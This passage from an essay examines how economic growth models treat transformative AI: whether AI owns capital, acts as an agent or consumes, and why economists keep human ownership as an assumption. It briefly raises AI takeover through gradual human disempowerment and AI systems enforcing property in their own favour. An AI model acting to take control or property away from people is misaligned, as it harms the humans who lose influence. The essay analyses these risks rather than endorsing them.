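Kulveit complains that people present narrow analyses as broad ones, often without meaning to. A paper's mathematics follows from its assumptions, but people leave those assumptions out when they repeat the conclusion in blog posts, tweets and passing references. Kulveit would like economists to say whether AI systems are agents in their models, how the models treat AI consumption, whether AI owns capital and what system of government fits the economy they describe. Sytsma states this kind of limit by saying that the RAND model does not include AI misbehaviour. The statement takes a sentence or two and stops readers from treating the extra growth in Agent World as evidence that autonomous agents would be safe.

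Another reader objected that Kulveit was criticising introductory macroeconomics and ignoring economists who explain property rights instead of assuming them. Harold Demsetz, for example, argued that property rights emerge when their benefits outweigh the cost of enforcing them. If AI makes monitoring cheap, we should then expect people to define and enforce property rights more strictly. This is a fair criticism of the essay, but Demsetz's argument doesn't establish whose property would be safer, and if AI systems did the monitoring, it might be theirs rather than people's.

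### Why economists seldom change the assumptions

Growiec, commenting on the essay, largely blamed academic publishing. He wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and journal editors prefer to play it safe, so publishing papers on transformative AI is "a nightmare". Economists who make small changes to established models can publish much more easily, but he thinks their results are probably irrelevant or misleading. He offered his own hardware–software framework as an attempt to avoid this.

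This is one economist's testimony, and his own work is at stake. Mainstream economists now write about very advanced AI. Restrepo wrote his chapter on full automation for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, and Korinek and colleagues thank Acemoglu and more than twenty others for comments on their scenarios. But in Restrepo's chapter, people still own the computers. Leading economists seem willing to consider full automation, and Growiec's complaint may apply mostly to models that also change who owns things and who makes decisions.

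Economists may also avoid such models because they consider AI ownership unlikely, or because they have no data. Barkan observes that most economic research is empirical, and that data from today's society are of limited use for studying a future reshaped by AI. A reader with a master's degree in economics questioned whether such models would have any purpose. They argued that economics exists to help people live better, and that people would no longer make policy in a world where AI had legal personhood and could easily change what people wanted. But people make policy now, and they need to know what would follow if they let AI own property.

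### If people and organisations set the pace

The omissions would matter less if AI changed the economy slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat the obstacles as permanent. They would study how to make trials faster.

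They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This obstacle could be temporary, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, likewise look beyond the skills of individual systems, arguing that AI transforms the economy once agents pass certain thresholds in coordinating with one another. Better AI might solve the problem of coordination between agents fairly quickly, but it would not necessarily make a hospital or a legislature change any faster.

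If Kapoor and colleagues are right, several standard assumptions are reasonable for as long as people remain the bottleneck. Human work stays essential, so a model can keep a substantial labour share. Classifying AI as capital is also easier to defend. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. AI without that autonomy would have no purposes of its own to spend money on, so a model could count only human consumption without leaving anything out.

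Kapoor and colleagues' view gives less support to the assumptions that machines do what their owners decide and that every property claim holds. They treat alignment as only one of many defences against AI risks, and they want society to become more resilient because they expect highly capable models to be widely available. They value existing institutions as a source of stability, but think these institutions need serious reform to keep working. A growth model that takes courts and governments as given assumes this stability without accounting for the need for reform.

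Slow change doesn't prevent a takeover either, since the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities. But slow change would give people more time to notice that they were losing influence and to respond.

Economists also can't use this view to defend human ownership in models of full automation. Restrepo, like Trammell and Patel, describes an economy that no longer needs human work to grow. The argument that people will keep control of that economy because organisations change slowly depends on a bottleneck that the model has removed.
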